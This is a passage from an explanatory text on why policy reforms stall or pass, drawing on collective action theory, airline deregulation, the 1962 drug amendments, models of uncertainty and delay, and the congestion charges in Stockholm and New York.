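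The economist Mancur Olson explained this imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Everyone in a group benefits from a political victory, including those who did nothing to win it, so each member is tempted to leave the work to others. Eleven companies with millions of dollars at stake can overcome this problem more easily than millions of people who would each gain a few dollars. Melnick gives the example of clean air, which benefits each resident slightly while the costs of regulation fall on relatively few companies.

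Lecture slides from the University of Chicago (2023) contain a simple model of the problem. In a version with invented figures, two residents support a rule and one company opposes it, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of those who lobby. Lobbying costs $500. The rule is worth $900 to each resident, and defeating it is worth $10,000 to the company, so the company lobbies.

A resident who lobbies alone spends $500 for a 50% chance of winning, worth $450, and so loses $50 on average. If both lobby, their chance rises to two-thirds, worth $600 to each, and each comes out $100 ahead. But if one resident is already lobbying, the other can do nothing and still have a 50% chance, worth $450. Neither therefore lobbies, and the company faces no opposition, although both residents would be better off if they lobbied together.

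The political scientist James Q. Wilson used the distribution of a proposal's costs and benefits to predict what kind of politics it would create. The examples below come from Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*.

| | A few people benefit | Many people benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A few people pay | Interest-group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing a tax loophole) |
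| Many people pay | Client politics (river and harbour projects) | Majoritarian politics (higher welfare payments) |

Many long-recommended reforms would impose costs on a small group and spread the benefits across many people. Olson's argument suggests that such reforms should fail, but Wilson thought they could pass if a policy entrepreneur found a way to speak for the people who would benefit. Wansley (2015) recommends "fighting fire with fire", which means recruiting another industry that would profit from the reform. This can give the reform a concentrated group of supporters to match its opponents, although the new ally may want a law that suits its own business.

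### How opponents slow a reform

Opponents can keep quiet while a reform is stalled, but they have to do more once it starts to advance. The airlines tried several approaches in 1977. At the time, the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), a federal regulator, decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares.

The airlines disputed the evidence. Reformers pointed to cheap airlines that flew only within California or Texas, outside the CAB's control. Opponents replied that these airlines flew short, busy routes and had no duty to serve small towns. They also said the estimate of $1.4 billion in savings rested on unwarranted assumptions.

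C. E. Meyer, the president of Trans World Airlines, urged the Senate to delay reform and meanwhile let airlines change fares by up to 15% a year, according to an airline newsletter's report, *Airlines fly different directions on deregulation* (1977). He wanted further changes only if someone could show that they would not endanger the basic air system. Nobody could show this without trying the changes, so his condition could have postponed reform indefinitely.

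Other opponents accepted the reformers' aim but opposed a new law. Edwin Colodny, who ran Allegheny Airlines, said better administration of the existing statute would achieve most of what reformers wanted.

Opponents can also try to narrow a bill or make it temporary. An association of local airlines asked Congress to begin with only the busiest markets. Senator George McGovern of South Dakota proposed making the new freedom to enter routes an experiment that would end in 1985, but the Senate rejected his proposal by 72 votes to 21. If a law passes, companies can still seek a later deadline, as the railroads did with train control.

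An airline that sincerely expected a law to ruin service to small towns would also have disputed the evidence and asked for more study, so these actions do not prove bad faith.

### Airline deregulation

Economists had criticised the CAB for years. Richard Caves found in 1962 that large airlines had no cost advantage that would justify federal control over who could enter the business. Michael Levine in 1965 and William Jordan in 1970 found that airlines operating only within California charged about half as much as CAB airlines. Bailey, who served on the CAB while it was dismantling its own controls, writes in *Air Transportation Deregulation* that the California airlines were also generally profitable.

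The CAB meanwhile kept competitors out. Between 1950 and the beginning of 1978, it accepted none of the 79 airlines that applied to join those flying major interstate routes. Even an established airline could wait years for a route. Continental Airlines sued after eight years of trying to get permission to fly between Denver and San Diego, according to the Library of Congress (2022).

#### The 1975 hearings

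Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) in 1975 as chair of a Judiciary subcommittee on administrative procedure, although the Commerce Committee's aviation subcommittee normally handled airlines. A former transport official writes on FindLaw that President Gerald Ford's administration, which was preparing its own bill, welcomed Kennedy's subcommittee as a "friendly forum".

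Stephen Breyer, a law professor who later joined the Supreme Court, organised the hearings around whether fares were too high, whether the CAB had blocked new competitors and whether reform would hurt small communities.

The investigators compared fares on two routes. Pacific Southwest Airlines charged $18.75 to fly 338 miles from San Francisco to Los Angeles, while CAB airlines charged $41.67 to fly 399 miles from Boston to Washington. Both routes carried similar numbers of passengers, and weather added nothing to the cost. However, Pacific Southwest fitted 158 seats into a Boeing 727 and filled 60% of them, while American Airlines fitted 121 and filled 55%.

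That is about 95 passengers per flight, compared with 67. If each flight cost the same to operate, Pacific Southwest's cost per passenger would be about 30% lower, which explains much but not all of the gap in fares. The airlines' trade association could account for only about $6 of the $20 to $30 difference on most routes.

#### The regulator changes course

The CAB responded to the hearings by setting up a review committee, which recommended deregulation. John Robson, who became chairman in 1975, asked Congress to reduce the board's powers. Alfred Kahn, an economist who took over in 1977, went further without waiting for a law. The CAB allowed deeper discounts and made opponents of a new route show why the board should reject it, as Delta's vice chairman recalled in *Deregulation* (Maurer, 1981).

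Lower fares gave legislators some evidence that competition would not immediately ruin the industry. Kahn's changes also meant that defeating the bill would no longer preserve the old system. Airlines would still face his changes, but without the timetable and temporary protections that Congress might offer.

Albert Casey, the head of American Airlines, opposed Kennedy's bill but said that passing some legislation mattered most. He explained in a published debate that insurance companies were refusing to finance new aircraft because they did not know what the rules would be (Kennedy, Casey and colleagues, 1977, *Competition in the Airlines*).

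#### The airlines divide

In September 1976 United, the largest airline, said that it did not fear deregulation. Continental and Airwest also supported it by June 1977, according to FEE's *The Effects of Airline Regulation* (1984). Walker (2023), in *Deregulation of the U.S. Airline Industry*, counts United as the only major airline that did not oppose the change openly or tacitly. On either account, the industry could no longer claim to be unanimous. United's position makes sense if it expected its size to be an advantage, as Colodny's smaller airline feared it would be.

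Air cargo was easier to deregulate than passenger service. The four all-cargo airlines wanted more freedom, and passenger airlines, which carried freight below the cabin, concentrated on the passenger bill and said little about cargo. When the combined bill stalled, Senator Howard Cannon introduced an amendment covering only cargo. President Jimmy Carter signed it in November 1977, almost a year before the passenger law. Shares in Federal Express rose from $9.16 to $34.75 in about two months.

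The cargo and passenger bills make an unusually good comparison because the same Congress considered both and the same agency regulated both businesses. The cargo bill removed controls more completely, but it passed first. Its main beneficiaries were a few companies that knew exactly what they would gain, and their lawyers worked closely with the committees.

#### Concessions and votes

The passenger bill required more bargaining, and the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote it over 18 markup sessions. The committee guaranteed air service to small communities until 1988, with subsidies where necessary. It offered up to three years of compensation to workers who lost their jobs and let each airline temporarily protect a few routes from new competitors.

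Supporters strengthened the bill on the Senate floor in April 1978. They voted 69 to 23 to require the CAB to approve a new service unless it found the service would be against the public interest, according to Voteview's *95th Congress > Senate > Vote 761* (1978). The Senate then passed the bill by 83 votes to 9. The House approved the final text in October by 356 votes to 6, Voteview records, and Carter signed it that month. The law phased out control of routes and fares and closed the CAB at the start of 1985.

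In *Airline Deregulation Legislation*, Carter (1978) presented the bill as a step against inflation. Rising prices made cheaper fares more attractive to politicians, but inflation had been a problem for years and was not a sudden disaster.

#### Why the airlines lost

At the time, many economists believed that a regulated industry usually "captured" its regulator and ran it for its own benefit. Levine, who wrote the 1965 California study and later worked under Kahn at the CAB, argued in *Revisionism Revised?* (1981) that this theory could not explain the outcome, because a well-funded industry had fought the reform and a regulator had given up its own power. He concluded that legislators who had doubted the reform, such as Cannon, had come to believe it was in the public interest.

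Another explanation is that the airlines had little profit left to defend. They could not compete on price, so they competed with extra flights and better meals until most of the profit was gone. Their return on investment averaged 3.6% over five years, although the CAB allowed 12%. McDonnell's *What caused airline deregulation* describes the wider dispute over whether interest groups or reformers with new ideas brought about the change.

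Low profits may help explain why United was willing to break with the other airlines, but not why most of them kept fighting reform or why so few members of Congress voted with them. The evidence from California and Texas probably swayed Congress, because it let legislators support lower fares without relying entirely on theory.

### The 1962 drug amendments

Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in December 1959, and his main concern was high prices. A 1938 law required companies to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within a limited time, the company could start selling the drug.

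Kefauver's 1961 bill would have required proof that drugs were effective. It would also have forced companies to license their patents to competitors after three years, in return for royalties. Drug companies strongly opposed the patent plan, and the American Medical Association argued that doctors rather than officials should judge whether a drug worked.

In June 1962, administration officials and staff for senior members of the Judiciary Committee met industry representatives without Kefauver and agreed on a much weaker bill. He denounced the deal on the Senate floor, but his opponents had the votes on the committee at the time.

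The following month the *Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking for better evidence of its safety. The drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries. President John F. Kennedy then asked for stronger provisions, and the Senate passed a bill by 78 votes to none on 23 August. Kennedy signed the final law on 10 October.

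| Provision | Connection with thalidomide | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FDA must approve a drug before sale | Close, since delay had protected Americans | Enacted |
| Tighter rules on testing drugs on patients | Close, since US doctors had given out trial tablets | Enacted |
| Proof that a drug works | Weak, since thalidomide did work as a sedative | Enacted |
| Compulsory patent licences | None | Dropped |

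Thalidomide made it hard for senators to defend a weak drug bill, which helped pass a requirement that would not have prevented the harm the drug caused. It did not revive the part of the bill that threatened the industry's prices, so although the companies lost the vote, they kept their patents, where they had the most to lose.

### Advocacy coalitions

The advocacy coalition framework, which Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed in the 1980s, treats disputes like these as contests between coalitions whose members share beliefs about policy and may work together for decades.

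Sabatier and Weible divide these beliefs into three layers. "Deep core" beliefs concern basic values, such as how far to trust markets or government. "Policy core" beliefs apply those values to a whole policy area. "Secondary" beliefs concern details, such as the size of a subsidy.

In the airline debate, Maurer described air transport as close to a public utility, which should serve small towns in return for protection from competition. Robson compared airlines to drug stores, which open wherever someone expects to make a profit. These views were opposing policy core beliefs. Negotiators could settle secondary matters, such as whether airlines could cut fares by 35% or 55% without permission.

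According to the framework, shared policy core beliefs hold a coalition together, so allies may disagree about deeper values. Kennedy was a leading liberal, but the conservative senator James Buckley cosponsored his 1976 bill.

Coalitions are stable because people rarely abandon their policy core beliefs. They tend to trust evidence from allies and look for faults in evidence from the other side. They often see their opponents as more powerful and less honest than they really are, which makes compromise feel dangerous.

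The framework offers four routes to major change:

- An external shock, such as a recession or a change of government, gives one coalition new resources or allies.
- An internal shock, such as an accident in the policy area itself, discredits the dominant coalition.
- Learning from evidence gradually changes what people believe, usually about secondary matters first.
- Opponents negotiate an agreement, often because both sides find the stalemate intolerable.

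Knowt's *Policy Change*, a set of student notes, gives the hypothesis that at least one of these routes is necessary for major change but not sufficient. A higher level of government can also impose a change.

#### Can researchers tell the routes apart?

Researchers have applied the framework widely, mostly in Western democracies. Sabatier and Weible counted at least 54 new case studies since an earlier tally in 1998–99, only five of them by its creators or their students. This is encouraging because outsiders have less reason to defend the theory. Research on environmental reform had emphasised coordination in coalitions without explaining well how it works. Wesche (2025) searched more than 700 articles and examined 45 documents on the subject.

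However, a large number of applications does not show which route matters most. Both cases above appear to have used nearly all of the routes.

| Route | Airlines | Drugs |
|---|---|---|
| External shock | Inflation, a new president | A new president |
| Internal shock | The 1975 hearings, if they count | Thalidomide |
| Learning | Studies of California and Texas | Kefauver's hearings |
| Negotiation | Subsidies and route protection | Patent licences dropped |

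The hypothesis is also hard to disprove. Almost any ten-year study of American policy will include a recession, a change of president or both, so the researcher will nearly always find an external shock. Shocks that produced no reform don't count against the hypothesis either, because the claim is only that a shock may be necessary. As with policy windows, a fair test would have to include reforms that failed.

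The framework is more useful for explaining why opposition lasts. Three years after the law passed, Maurer still disagreed with much of the reformers' reasoning, but Delta's interests had changed faster than his beliefs. The airline had adapted to the law and now supported closing the CAB early.

### A new image and a new venue

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones focus more on attention. In their theory of punctuated equilibrium, most policies change little for long periods and a few then change drastically. Cairney and Jones explain that policymakers can consider only a few subjects at once, so they leave most to specialists who generally support the existing policy.

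A stable policy usually has a favourable public image and a sympathetic venue, the institution that makes the decisions. If the image changes, outsiders take an interest, and some of them work in institutions with no commitment to the old policy. Hearings or rulings by these institutions then attract more attention, which changes the image further.

Airline regulation fits this description well. For decades it had the image of an orderly system that brought air travel to the whole country. At one of Kennedy's hearings, a constituent asked why he was working on airlines when she had never been on a plane. He replied that this was what he was trying to fix, according to a participant in Airlines for America's *A Better Flight Plan*. His answer turned a technical dispute about routes into a question of who could afford to fly.

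The change of venue was important because it let Kennedy's subcommittee publicise the problem, but the Commerce Committee still controlled the bill. That committee began its own hearings in April 1976, three months after Kennedy's report, perhaps partly because its members did not want to lose control of the subject. Opponents can change the venue too, as they did when they negotiated the weaker drug bill in a meeting that excluded Kefauver.

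### When opposition gives way

Divisions among opponents are often the first sign that a blocked reform may pass. An industry united against a bill may warn legislators who support it that the bill will destroy jobs. That warning is less convincing if the largest company says it can accept the bill.

Compensation can help when a reform's losers are easy to identify and cheap to compensate. Small towns cared more about keeping flights than about keeping the CAB, so a guarantee of service dealt with their main objection. Compensating an industry is much harder when the purpose of the reform is to reduce its profits. Kefauver could not have paid drug companies for their lost patent income without giving up most of the savings he wanted for patients.

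Opponents may also accept a bill because they fear something worse. In the mid-1960s American carmakers stopped resisting federal limits on exhaust emissions after California had adopted its own limits and other states were considering doing the same. A single national rule was cheaper to meet than several different ones, and the companies wanted it to override state law. Such a deal can bring a national law sooner but leave some states with weaker rules than they would have chosen.

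Opponents' own conduct sometimes strengthens a reform. General Motors hired private investigators to look into the life of Ralph Nader, a lawyer who had criticised the safety of its cars. The company's president apologised to a Senate subcommittee in March 1966, and in June the Senate passed a car safety bill by 76 to 0. The scandal made Nader famous and the industry's objections harder to defend, although President Lyndon Johnson had proposed a safety law before it broke.

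Backlash of this kind is probably uncommon, since most lobbying attracts little attention. It also requires a bill that legislators can quickly strengthen. The drug companies' private deal in June 1962 might have succeeded if the thalidomide story had appeared a year later, after Congress had passed the weaker bill.

These examples all come from reforms that passed, so they cannot show how often a divided or compensated industry gives way.

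### When opponents have a point

Organised opponents have a stake in the outcome, but they often know the industry better than anyone else. In 1977 the airlines made specific predictions about deregulation, so some of them can be checked.

The opponents were wrong about fares overall. Frank Borman, the president of Eastern Air Lines, told the Senate that the bills would not lower fares. By 2005 average fares were about 30% below what the CAB's old formula would have produced, according to research that Bailey cites, and passengers gained about $28 billion that year. Fares fell more on long routes than on short ones, so Colodny was right that the benefits would be uneven.

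Colodny and Borman were closer to the truth when they warned that a few large airlines might come to dominate. Deregulators relied on studies that found smaller airlines could operate as cheaply as large ones, but a former deregulator, writing in The American Prospect (1992), later called those studies superficial. Airlines quickly reorganised their routes around large hubs, which Bailey says reformers had not anticipated, and by 1981 Maurer could list several mergers.

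Even so, few of the opponents wanted the old system back. Colodny, whose airline had become USAir, wrote in 1984 that re-regulation would be "a step backward".

Opposition also improved the bill. Airlines had claimed for years that profits from busy routes paid for flights to small towns, although Kennedy's investigators found no significant subsidy of this kind. The new law paid directly for the small-town flights the government wanted to keep. Levine thought this was better because taxpayers could see what each service cost, and airlines soon matched the subsidised flights more closely to demand.

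It is harder to show that opponents were right to stop a proposal completely, because a law that never passes has no results to examine. Drug companies said the compulsory licences in Kefauver's plan would reduce spending on research. Canada later used such licences widely and got cheaper medicines, but it was a small part of the world market and could benefit from research that American sales paid for, so its experience can't show what the plan would have done in the United States.

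The law that created the CAB's powers passed in 1938 without effective opposition. The existing airlines wanted regulation, and the people most likely to lose from it were future passengers and the founders of airlines that did not yet exist. Levine believes Congress was trying to serve the public and made a mistake. A senator assured his colleagues that the bill would not freeze out new competitors, but over the next 38 years the CAB admitted no new airlines to the major interstate routes.

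## Uncertainty about a reform's effects

A reform can fail because the people it would help do not know they would benefit. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) showed that this can happen even when every voter is rational and knows that most people would gain.

Suppose 100 voters are deciding on a reform. Forty know they will gain 1. Of the other 60, 20 will gain 1 and 40 will lose 1, but none of them knows which group they are in. Each of the 60 has a one-third chance of gaining and a two-thirds chance of losing, so each has an expected loss of one-third.

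| Voters | Expected result | Vote beforehand | Actual result | Vote afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 who know they will gain | +1 | For | +1 | For |
| 20 who will gain without knowing it | −1/3 | Against | +1 | For |
| 40 who will lose without knowing it | −1/3 | Against | −1 | Against |

The reform fails by 60 votes to 40. If someone had imposed it, 60 voters would have wanted to keep it, and the total gain would have been 20.

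Fernandez and Rodrik developed their model with trade reform in mind. Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey all opened their economies under authoritarian governments and against the wishes of business, which later became the policy's strongest defender. Business owners could not easily have predicted which firms would succeed as exporters. Because all four reforms lasted, they illustrate the model but don't test it.

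### What the result depends on

The voters in the example care only about their own gains and losses. If 11 of the 60 uncertain voters gave more weight to the total gain, the reform would pass.

They are also risk-neutral, meaning they value a gamble at its average result. Voters who dislike risk would be even more opposed. Each vote counts the same however much the voter stands to gain or lose, so 40 people with a certain gain of 1 each cannot outvote 60 with an expected loss of one-third each.

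Finally, nobody can credibly promise to compensate the losers. The 60 winners gain 60 in total and the 40 losers lose 40, so the winners could cover every loss and still come out ahead. But once the reform is in place, the winners are a majority and can vote to stop paying, so voters who foresee this will ignore the promise.

Uncertainty can also lead a majority to vote for a reform that will hurt them. In another of Fernandez and Rodrik's examples, 10 of 100 voters know they will gain 0.3 each. The other 90 don't know whether they will be among the 20 who gain 0.3 or the 70 who lose 0.067. Each of the 90 therefore expects a gain of about 0.015, so all 100 vote for the reform, even though 70 will lose from it.

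Those 70 can repeal the reform once they discover they have lost. But if voters reject a reform, they don't learn who would have gained, so they have no reason to vote differently next time. Fernandez and Rodrik conclude that uncertainty favours existing policy overall.

A comment by Ciccone, also titled *Resistance to Reform* (2004), qualifies this conclusion. A reform encourages people to move into the activities it rewards, and those who have moved will then vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it had they known everything beforehand. An enacted reform can therefore be hard to reverse even if it was unpopular at first.

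If the model is right, another commission report showing that a reform would benefit the country may change few votes. The voters in the example already know the total gain is 20, but each of the 60 still needs to know whether he or she will be among the winners.

### Waiting for the other side to pay

Reforms can also stall when everyone agrees on the remedy but not on who should bear its cost. Alesina and Drazen (1989) describe this in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* as a war of attrition, in which each side accepts continuing losses and hopes the other will give up first.

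In their model, a government loses tax revenue and covers the gap by borrowing and printing money. The resulting inflation hurts two groups, and either can block a solution. Higher taxes would end the inflation, but one group has to pay more than half of them. Each group knows how much delay hurts it but not how much delay hurts the other.

For example, suppose the side that concedes pays 70 of a tax bill of 100 and the other side pays 30, so winning is worth 40. If another month of inflation costs a group 2, it should wait as long as its opponent has more than a 5% chance of conceding that month, since 5% of 40 is 2. An opponent that suffers badly from inflation would probably give up early, so each month without a concession suggests that the opponent can hold out. Eventually the group that loses more from waiting concedes.

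Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006) point out in *Who Adjusts and When?* that the delay depends on both the unequal split of the taxes and each group's uncertainty about the other's costs. If the groups had to split the taxes equally, neither would gain by waiting. If each knew the other's costs, the weaker group would see that it was going to lose and concede at once.

A crisis raises the cost of waiting. If the monthly cost rises from 2 to 6, the group will wait only while the chance of a concession is above 15%, so it gives up sooner. A crisis could leave the country better off if ending the delay saves more than the crisis costs. Anything that makes inflation easier to live with, such as foreign aid or wages that rise automatically with prices, has the opposite effect.

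In Alesina and Drazen's historical cases, governments often succeeded with a plan that had already failed, which fits the model. Raymond Poincaré stabilised France's finances in 1926 with a programme that closely resembled his programme of 1924. Israel's government had already rejected much of the plan that succeeded in July 1985.

But the French right had also consolidated its power by 1926, and the working class bore a disproportionate share of the cost. The left may have conceded because waiting had become too harmful, or it may have lost the power to block the plan. Tsebelis's veto player theory would explain the second possibility without a war of attrition.

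The model applies only if both sides would rather have the remedy on bad terms than go without it. The long deadlock over oil-spill liability roughly meets this condition, since both chambers of Congress wanted a law. The gun control debate does not, because many opponents think the remedy itself is harmful.

### Do crises bring economic reform?

Economists have tested the effect of crises more often than any other part of this theory. In *Do Crises Induce Reform?*, Mahmalat and Curran (2018) call the idea that economic crises lead to reform one of the most widely accepted in their field, but say its mechanism is still not fully understood.

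The most favourable evidence concerns efforts to stop high inflation or cut large budget deficits, which economists call stabilisations. Alesina and colleagues found that these were more likely just after an election and during a crisis, especially when the government was strong, for example when one party controlled both the executive and the legislature. International Monetary Fund (IMF) programmes had a weak effect at best on whether stabilisations occurred.

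These results are hard to interpret because a country without high inflation has nothing to stabilise. Very bad years also tend to be followed by better ones, even if the government does nothing. Easterly and Drazen (2001), in an article also called *Do Crises Induce Reform?*, dealt with this by comparing countries in extreme trouble with those in moderate trouble. If countries recovered only by luck, the worst performers should improve but still do worse on average than the moderate ones. Instead, countries with extremely high inflation later did better than those with moderately high inflation.

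They found the same pattern for the black market premium, the gap between the official exchange rate and the street rate. They did not find it for budget deficits, current account deficits or shrinking economies. The result therefore depends on the kind of crisis, even in this relatively favourable study.

#### Studies that found no effect, or the opposite

The evidence is much weaker for liberalisation, the removal of government controls on trade, banking and other markets. In *Policies in Hard Times*, Gokmen, Nannicini and colleagues (2021) studied 70 countries from 1973 to 2006. They compared policy changes in the year of a financial crisis and the four years after it with changes in countries that had not recently had a crisis. Most of the 306 crises were banking crises, bouts of inflation above 20% or defaults on foreign debt.

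Financial crises had no significant effect on liberalisation in democracies, but autocratic governments reversed liberalisation in several sectors after a crisis. Gokmen and colleagues suggest that autocrats feared losing power and tried to please established business interests. Democracies became less politically stable after a crisis and more likely to need the IMF. The researchers think these competing pressures may have produced a stalemate.

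Saka et al. (2018) also found that governments worldwide responded to financial crises by intervening more in financial markets, although liberalisation later resumed. Their evidence for the European Union was too weak to support either finding. In *Crises, What Crises?*, Campos, Hsiao and Nugent (2010) examined trade and labour-market reforms in about 100 countries between 1960 and 2000 and found that political crises influenced reform more than economic crises did.

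The positive and null results may be compatible. Almost everyone agrees that inflation of several hundred per cent has to stop, so the main argument is about who pays, as in a war of attrition. There is less agreement that a banking crisis calls for liberalisation, because many people will conclude that banks had too much freedom. A law that restricts banks counts as a reversal in these studies, although its supporters would call it a reform. The two parties in the United States can likewise draw opposite lessons from a mass shooting.

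#### Elections during a recession

Politicians also have a good reason not to reform during a crisis. In *Navigating the Treacherous Political Economy of Structural Reform*, Furceri, Ostry and colleagues (2024) studied liberalisation and democratic elections since the 1970s. A major reform raised economic output by about 1% after five years, but by very little at first. Governments that introduced one in an election year lost nearly three percentage points of the vote, and almost twice that if the economy was weak. Reforms earlier in the term had no significant effect on the vote.

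Voters may blame the reform for a recession that had other causes. They may also be reacting to real harm, since workers who lose their jobs because of a reform find it harder to get new ones in a recession. The true penalty could be larger than these figures, because governments tend to attempt unpopular reforms when they have enough support to survive them. The estimated penalty was indeed larger in elections whose dates the government could not choose.

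A crisis can therefore increase the harm from both delay and reform. Alesina and Drazen's argument covers only the harm from delay, which may be one reason the tests give such mixed results.

Research on crises and public policy more generally is less rigorous. *Unpacking the multidimensional relationship between crisis and policy change* (Capano, Mastroianni and Profeti, 2026) reviewed 86 studies covering 121 cases and found a definition of "crisis" in only 36% of the cases. About 85% of the studies reported a change in policy, but the review included only studies that discussed how crises and change are connected, so this figure doesn't measure how often a crisis leads to reform.

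### When nobody knows whom a rule will favour

Uncertainty can also make agreement easier. In Fernandez and Rodrik's example, if the 40 known winners did not know they would win, each of the 100 voters would have a 60% chance of gaining 1 and a 40% chance of losing 1. Each voter's expected gain would be 0.2, and the reform would pass unanimously. It would also pass if everyone knew how they would do. It fails when only those 40 know their outcome.

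The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made a similar argument about constitutions in the 1960s, and economists now call it the "veil of uncertainty". Constitutional rules last a long time, so people who cannot tell whether a rule will help or hurt them have a reason to choose one that works well for everybody.

Suppose a loophole lets the party holding a certain office gain 6 units while the other party loses 10. If both parties have an even chance of holding the office, each would lose 2 on average and should support closing the loophole. If one party has an 80% chance of holding the office, it would gain 2.8 on average and should want to keep the loophole. Under this theory, the best time to fix such a rule is well before anyone knows who will next benefit from it.

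#### The Electoral Count Reform Act

The Electoral Count Act of 1887 set out how Congress counts the electoral votes that choose the president. Legal scholars had long criticised it as ambiguous. After losing the 2020 election, President Donald Trump pressed Vice President Mike Pence, who presided over the count, to reject or return votes from several states. Pence refused, and on 6 January 2021 Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol during the count.

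The Electoral Count Reform Act became law in December 2022. It confirms that the vice president has no power to settle disputes over electoral votes. It also raises the number of signatures needed to object to a state's votes from one member of each chamber to one-fifth of each chamber.

The timing fits the veil argument fairly well. The next electoral vote count was two years away, and neither party could know who would win the election or control Congress. Both parties had used the old rules to object, Democrats to Ohio's votes in 2005 and Republicans to Arizona's and Pennsylvania's in 2021. A Senate committee approved the bill by 14 votes to 1.

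But the parties were only partly uncertain. The vice president at the next electoral count would almost certainly be Kamala Harris, a Democrat, which gave Republicans a particular reason to limit the office's power. Democrats were more worried about another round of Republican objections. Each party could see a specific danger that the bill would remove, so their agreement was closer to an exchange than to a choice behind a veil of ignorance.

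The shock of 6 January is a strong rival explanation. The parties had been uncertain about future elections since 1887, so uncertainty cannot explain why Congress acted in 2022. The disputed election of 2000 had also drawn attention to how presidents are chosen, but Congress did not amend the 1887 act then.

The shock alone was not enough, though. In January 2022 the same Senate blocked a large Democratic voting rights bill, which Republicans saw as a federal takeover of elections that would help their opponents. This comparison suggests that the attack put election law on the agenda, while uncertainty about who would benefit helped the narrower bill win support from both parties. The comparison is only suggestive, because the voting rights bill would also have changed far more.

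The two parties also responded differently to the attack. Only nine Republicans voted for the House version in September 2022. The Senate version then became law as part of a large government spending bill, so there was no separate final vote to show how many members supported it.

### Trials, sunsets, phasing and compensation

Reformers can design a law to reduce uncertainty or to limit how much uncertainty weakens support. A trial, the obvious way to do this, would not help in Fernandez and Rodrik's example. The 60 uncertain voters know that a majority will want to keep the reform after the trial, so voting for a trial carries the same risk for them as voting for the reform.

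A trial works better if voters are unsure whether the reform will work for anyone. Suppose there is a 50% chance that every voter gains 2 a year and a 50% chance that every voter loses 3 a year. A permanent law then has an expected loss of 5 per voter over ten years. With a one-year trial, voters can keep the reform if it works and end it if it doesn't, so each either gains 20 over the ten years or loses only 3, for an expected gain of 8.5. This assumes that a failed trial will end, and voters who doubt that may still reject the trial.

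A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it, as in a draft federal AI law. This can reassure doubters, and it gives legislators a deadline for reviewing the evidence. Veto points usually protect an existing law from repeal, but under a sunset clause they help its opponents, who need only block the renewal.

A sunset clause can also reduce support for a reform. Fernandez and Rodrik show that people may reject a temporary reform they would have accepted as a permanent one, because adapting to it is expensive. For example, a firm that had to spend $3 million on new equipment to gain $1 million a year would be $7 million ahead after ten years, but would lose $1 million if the law expired after two. Supporters of airline deregulation had a similar reason to oppose George McGovern's temporary version, since an airline would hesitate to buy aircraft for routes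 it might lose.

Phasing in a reform gives people time to adapt and can postpone the most visible costs until after an election. But it may also postpone the benefits, which Furceri and colleagues' results suggest are already slow to appear. Opponents can also use the extra time to seek further delay.

Compensation is more credible if the potential losers receive it before the vote, because they don't have to rely on a promise. The 40 known winners in the original example could each pay 0.55, which would give each of the 60 uncertain voters about 0.37. That is slightly more than their expected loss of one-third, so all 100 voters should support the reform. However, it would be difficult to get the 40 to pay, since each would prefer to leave it to the others.

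### Congestion charges in Stockholm and New York

A congestion charge is a fee for driving in a crowded area at busy times. Economists have recommended such charges since the 1950s. Drivers know what they will pay but can only guess how much time they will save.

#### Stockholm's trial

Stockholm's leading party, the Social Democrats, had promised before the 2002 election not to introduce a charge. Afterwards, it needed the Greens' support in the national parliament and agreed to a full-scale trial in return. The trial therefore did not need advance approval from the affected residents, which Fernandez and Rodrik would expect them to refuse.

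From January to July 2006, drivers paid 10 to 20 kronor each time they crossed a boundary around the inner city on a weekday, up to 60 kronor a day. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. Most of the lost traffic returned when the trial ended, which is good evidence that the charge had caused the drop. The city had also added bus services months before the charge began, but they had little effect on traffic.

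Before the trial, only about a third of residents supported the charge. In a referendum that September, about 51% of the city's voters supported it, 46% opposed it and the rest cast blank ballots. Several surrounding municipalities held their own votes, and most of those voters opposed the charge, so the result depended partly on whose votes counted. The charge became permanent in August 2007, and within a few years about 70% of residents supported it.

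Residents may have changed their minds because they saw that the charge worked. They may also have got used to it, or arranged their lives around it as Ciccone's argument predicts. The centre-right parties also gave their voters less reason to object. They had opposed the charge, but after winning the 2006 national election they kept it and planned to spend the revenue on roads.

#### New York's long delay

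New York's politicians had argued about charging drivers to enter Manhattan since at least the 1970s. In 2008 the City Council approved Mayor Michael Bloomberg's plan for an $8 charge, but it also needed the state's approval, and the State Assembly never voted on it.

The subway then deteriorated badly, and after a breakdown crisis in 2017 supporters could present the charge as a solution to that problem too. The state enacted it in 2019 as part of the annual budget, which had to pass. The revenue was to support $15 billion of borrowing for public transport. This helped win over transit riders, but it would have made a trial like Stockholm's difficult because lenders want a reliable source of repayment.

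A federal review delayed the start for several years. In June 2024, less than a month before a $15 charge was due to begin, Governor Kathy Hochul paused it, citing the cost to working families. In a statewide poll that spring, 63% of voters had opposed the charge and 25% had supported it. Congressional and state legislative elections were five months away, and many commentators thought she was trying to protect Democratic candidates in the suburbs. In November, just after the elections, she revived the charge at $9, with planned increases to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031.

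This sequence fits Furceri and colleagues' finding that timing matters, although they studied economic liberalisation rather than road charges. The sequence also combines phasing with compensation, because low-income drivers get a discount and the revenue goes to public transport.

The charge began on 5 January 2025. President Trump's administration withdrew federal approval the following month, but in May a federal judge blocked the attempt to end the programme. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which runs the charge, reported that about 27 million fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year than it would have expected without the charge, a reduction of about 11%. Revenue exceeded the $500 million target.

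Polls in early 2025 found that more New York City voters wanted to keep the charge than to end it, while voters statewide still leaned against it. The pollsters had changed their questions since 2024, so the size of the shift toward support is uncertain. Opinion moved in the same direction as in Stockholm, even though New Yorkers had neither a trial nor a referendum.

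## Frontier AI laws that have passed

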